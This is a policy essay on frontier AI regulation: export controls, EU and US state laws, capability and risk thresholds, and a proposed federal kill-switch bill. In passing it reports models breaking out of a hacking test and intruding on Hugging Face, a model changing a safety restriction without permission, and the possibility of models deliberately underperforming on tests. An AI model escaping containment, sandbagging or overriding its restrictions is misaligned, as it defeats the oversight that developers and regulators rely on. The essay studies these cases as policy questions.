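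Mayer Brown, citing press reports, describes a more serious problem than Anthropic does. In that account, an American company had told officials that researchers could reach the model's unrestricted hacking skills, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem minor. If Anthropic's account is right, it has a strong argument that the model added little risk, because a spy could have found the same flaws with GPT-5.5.

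The general risk was plausible, and three months later Anthropic itself reported that state actors of concern were getting around its access controls. But the order was a poor fit for that risk because it cut off every legitimate foreign customer as well as those actors. One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown points out that the department had said for years that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department the power it was already claiming. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

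On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and access returned on 1 July. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported the decision as part of closer federal oversight of new releases. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says that Anthropic had added safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Other developers therefore learned that the government could remove a model from sale, but not how they could prevent it.

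The government asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026), OpenAI said publicly that it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

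### What the June actions missed inside the companies

The export controls did affect internal use, but only for foreign employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. For two weeks, a French engineer at Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to use Mythos 5, while an American colleague could have kept using it to build its successor. Nationality is a poor predictor of whether an employee will misuse a model or whether the model will escape.

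The request to OpenAI concerned only the launch of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. On the same day, models reached the public internet during the security test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Officials had influenced which customers could use GPT-5.6, but the intrusion came from OpenAI's own testing of that model and another.

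### What triggers duties in Europe, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law on the most powerful models. All three use the computing power used in training as a first test, because a developer knows that figure before it knows what the model can do. The table compares the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, California's SB 53 as signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act as amended after the governor signed it in December 2025.

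| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10²⁵ operations in training. The European Commission can also designate other models. | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue | No minimum | More than $500 million a year for the strictest duties | More than $500 million a year for the strictest duties |
| What starts the duties | Putting the model on the EU market. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that they will. | Training a model starts the general duties. Release requires a report on that model. | Similar to California |
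| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework. Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. | Publish and follow a safety framework. Report incidents within 72 hours. |
| Internal use | Mostly exempt, unless it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights | The framework must cover it. The largest developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. | The framework must cover it |
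| Dates | Duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine on 2 August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027. | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be subject to Europe's strictest duties for general-purpose models but to neither American law. The thresholds will become worse guides to danger as training gets more efficient, because later models can reach the same ability with less computing power. The European Commission can partly address this by designating smaller models as subject to the strictest duties.

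The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to run lighter tests at set points, such as after a given amount of training. The act's duties depend on a model being put on the market, but the Code also covers work done before release. A model that a company never intends to sell in Europe could still escape these duties, as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion might have.

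California's SB 53 covers internal use more directly, but it mainly requires companies to assess the risk and report it. Companies send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency office, not the public. Neither SB 53 nor New York's amended RAISE Act lets officials block a release. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, banned releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed the ban. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but this power also applies to release.

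The Hugging Face case shows how hard it is to define a reportable incident. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but not if it does so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's models injured nobody and were taking a test of hacking. A lawyer could argue that the test was not designed to bring out deception, but it is far from clear that the law required OpenAI to report the incident, the most serious public case of its kind. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argued after the incidents that voluntary reports had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate, and more visibility into internal use.

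### Limits on capability, risk and permissions

Computing power only determines which developers a law covers. A rule then has to decide what they may do, and it can set the limit in three ways:

- A capability limit is a threshold of dangerous ability, like Anthropic's for biological weapons or OpenAI's Critical level.
- A risk limit states how likely a serious harm may be, and asks developers to show that they are below it.
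- A limit on use or permissions restricts the jobs a model may do, the systems it may reach or the actions it may take without approval.

In an example with invented figures, a coding model breaks into 4 out of 100 well-defended test systems. The capability limit is 5 out of 100. The risk limit allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that does $1 billion of damage. The permissions rule allows an AI agent with open internet access to change live systems only if a person approves each change.

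| How the company uses the model | Capability limit | Estimated yearly risk | Risk limit | Permissions rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers use it to fix code, with no internet access | Passes | 1 in 20,000 | Passes | Passes |
| Staff run 1,000 copies with internet access and the power to change training systems | Passes | 1 in 500 | Fails | Fails until a person approves changes |
| The company publishes the weights | Passes | 1 in 200 | Fails | Binds only users who obey it |

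The capability limit treats all three cases alike because the model is the same in each. If a small improvement raised its score from 4 to 6, the model would exceed the limit in all three, even though the danger to the customers fixing code would hardly have changed. That is a drawback when a law aims to prevent harm at the least cost. The advantage is that testers can measure the score before anyone decides how to use the model, provided the model does not hide what it can do.

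The risk limit gives the most sensible answers in the table, but only because the example supplies the probabilities. Real estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the internal risk were estimated at 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 500, the company could go ahead, so a company that wanted to do so would have an incentive to prefer the lower estimate. Aviation regulators can set numerical limits because they have data from decades of flights and failures, but nobody has comparable data on AI takeovers or biological attacks.

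In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. Companies would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use that limit to work out which capabilities require which safeguards. They would rely mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions. The researchers argue that regulators should eventually set the tolerable level of risk, and that risk estimates should count for more as they become more reliable. In the example, analysts might conclude that internal use exceeds the risk limit once a model can break into 3 systems out of 100. The threshold of 5 would then be too high for internal use, even if it was about right for customers.

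The permissions rule covers the dangerous internal use, and applying it doesn't require knowing the model's test score or the probability of disaster, so it would still work if the model had deliberately done badly on the test. But it depends on people obeying it and actually checking what they approve, and on the barriers holding. OpenAI had not given its models permission to use the internet in July. The rule does little to stop someone who has stolen the weights, since that person is already breaking the law.

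The EU AI Act also uses this third method. Separately from its rules on powerful models, it bans some uses of AI and puts stricter duties on others, such as hiring people or deciding who gets credit. These rules protect people subject to AI decisions, but were not designed for a developer that uses its own model to train the next one.

### Limits on building more capable models

Some proposals would apply well before release. In September 2026 OpenAI called for shared standards, including on when development should slow or stop. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, it proposed the principles of "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and of letting developers pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

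OpenAI pointed to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. A developer can calculate perplexity during training without giving the model a dangerous task, which is an advantage now that a hacking test has led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

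Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text in general, not how dangerous it is. Later training can make a model much better at working alone or exploiting software without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Scores also depend on which text the model reads and how the developer divides it into words, so companies would need a common test. A limit based on perplexity would probably need to be used with tests of specific dangerous abilities.

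Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, dismissed OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that a limit that can keep changing and has no number attached does not yet restrict anyone. The second principle could matter more, since it would require developers to prove that safeguards work before they build a stronger model. If someone outside OpenAI set the standard in advance, this principle would also be stronger than the rule under which the company cleared Astra.

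Earlier in the autumn, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that included alignment tests before deployment. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objected that large laboratories already did everything on its list. The rules would therefore cost OpenAI little but might be expensive for a smaller rival. A revenue threshold like California's reduces this problem but also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. Illinois has joined California and New York in having a state law, and OpenAI wants state laws to share a baseline that federal law can build on.

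Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and a way to control the pace of the most advanced development. The last three could affect a model that nobody outside the company can use. Embedded evaluators would have access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei notes that the White House has supported similar steps across the industry.

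Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and does not want compliance alone to shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points. He is more sceptical of Anthropic's belief that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because he thinks even the best company's precautions are woefully inadequate. If he is right, a law that makes every company copy Anthropic's precautions would help but not be enough.

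Anthropic has adopted a weaker form of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, Michael Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter, *AI: Reset to Zero*. The company is also delaying the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. The shorter voluntary wait illustrates why companies that support a limit still ask for a law, since a company that waits alone may fall behind those that don't.

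### The argument from competition

Opponents say American limits would help China. RANE argued in June that restricting releases and exports risked slowing American innovation and helping Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models. The argument is most convincing for limits on sales. A foreign bank that lost access to Fable 5 overnight could download a Chinese model the same day, and might be reluctant to depend on an American one again.

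It is less clear how much limits on internal research would shrink the American lead. If that lead is about six months, as Barry estimated for hacking, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to half of it. A wait before every new model could use up more. But rivals also learn from American models by copying their answers, so slower American progress might slow them down too. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take precautions, especially if it keeps restricting chip exports, and he wants to coordinate with China on safety.

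Staff at AI companies disagree about whether they can control the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder reports that staff at several companies signed a statement urging international coordination to pace this research. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he thought planning was better than panicking in a crisis, but he called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer laboratories to design the pacing system voluntarily before the US government steps in. Their signatures are stronger evidence that they are worried than that they agree on a law.

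### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down. The bill would apply to systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power at current cloud prices. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

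After an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request to the secretary would not suspend the order. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is only about 11 percent of Anthropic's daily sales in August, which were about $178 million, but the government could also go to court to enforce the order.

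*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the power as covering systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Under the bill, the secretary could use the power only after determining that an incident has occurred, but incidents include more than catastrophic harm. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage would qualify if the developer or operator did not intend the model's conduct. A model changing a safety restriction without permission would also qualify, even if nobody is hurt. Astra did this once when OpenAI replayed employees' tasks. If models often do this in real work, officials could receive so many reports that they overlook the serious ones.

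The bill might not have covered the intrusion that preceded it. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were in a structured test at the time. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the models broke out of the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. A much simpler bill would exclude only what stays inside the test.

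Whether the bill covers internal models is also unclear. It applies to a company that operates a covered technology, makes "such technology" available to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If this test applies to each model separately, a model that a company keeps for itself would never qualify. Astra, which went on sale in September 2026, would not be covered until at least 2027 because it had no revenue in 2025. If the test applies to a company's large models as a group, OpenAI would qualify through its existing products, and its internal models might be covered too. Congress could settle this by specifying that a company with enough revenue is covered for every model it trains or uses.

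A legal power to order a shutdown would also have done little in July. OpenAI could turn off its own test but did not realise for days that it needed to, and officials would have known even less. The requirement to maintain a working switch is still useful, because a kill switch reportedly failed at OpenAI in September. For open-weight models, neither a switch nor an order can shut down copies that other people have already downloaded.

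### Who should have the power to stop a model

Many people who want government to be able to stop dangerous models distrust the way it acted in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who called the action an arbitrary form of licensing after the fact and suspected that officials were using the law against a company they disliked. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and had labelled the company a supply chain risk. The dispute does not prove that the export controls were retaliation, but because the process was secret, the public has no good way to rule that out.

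The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that the administration completed its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The group argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. It worries that a president could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a company's model while clearing a competitor's. These abuses are hypothetical, but no public part of the June process would expose them.

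The think tank accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants Congress to require disclosure, give companies access to the courts and keep the ability to overrule the decision. Anthropic, the company most affected by the order, took a similar position on the day it lost Fable 5, saying government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

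The Kill Switch Act would provide a route to court and require reports to Congress, which is better than an unpublished letter. But it would exempt companies' nonpublic information from disclosure, so the public might still not see the evidence. The Trump administration would decide when to use the kill switch, as The Next Web points out in *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and what would justify it. These questions matter more once hospitals and banks depend on a model. The bill does require the secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems.

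### Which rules widen the internal-public gap

The executive order's inspection period could widen the gap between insiders and the public, because a developer can continue its internal work while the public waits. An extra 30 days of delay increases insiders' advantage by about 12 percent if the research speed-up from AI doubles every six months, and by 100 percent if it doubles every month. Inspection during development would avoid the extra delay, and the order allows developers to approach the government while a model is in training.

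OpenAI's proposed alignment tests before deployment would have a similar effect if a model that failed could stay in internal use. The EU's market trigger could too, if a company responded by selling in Europe later. SB 53 does not delay internal use or release, but it gives California officials some view of what companies are doing with models the public has not seen. Embedded evaluators would see much more, though they could publish their findings only if the company or the law let them.

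Amodei's speed limit would restrict the most worrying internal use, but it would not ensure that the public catches up before that use begins. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. With a 14-day wait from that date, they could have started using it to help build its successor on 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Even a 90-day wait would have ended on 25 May, before the public got Fable 5 in June.
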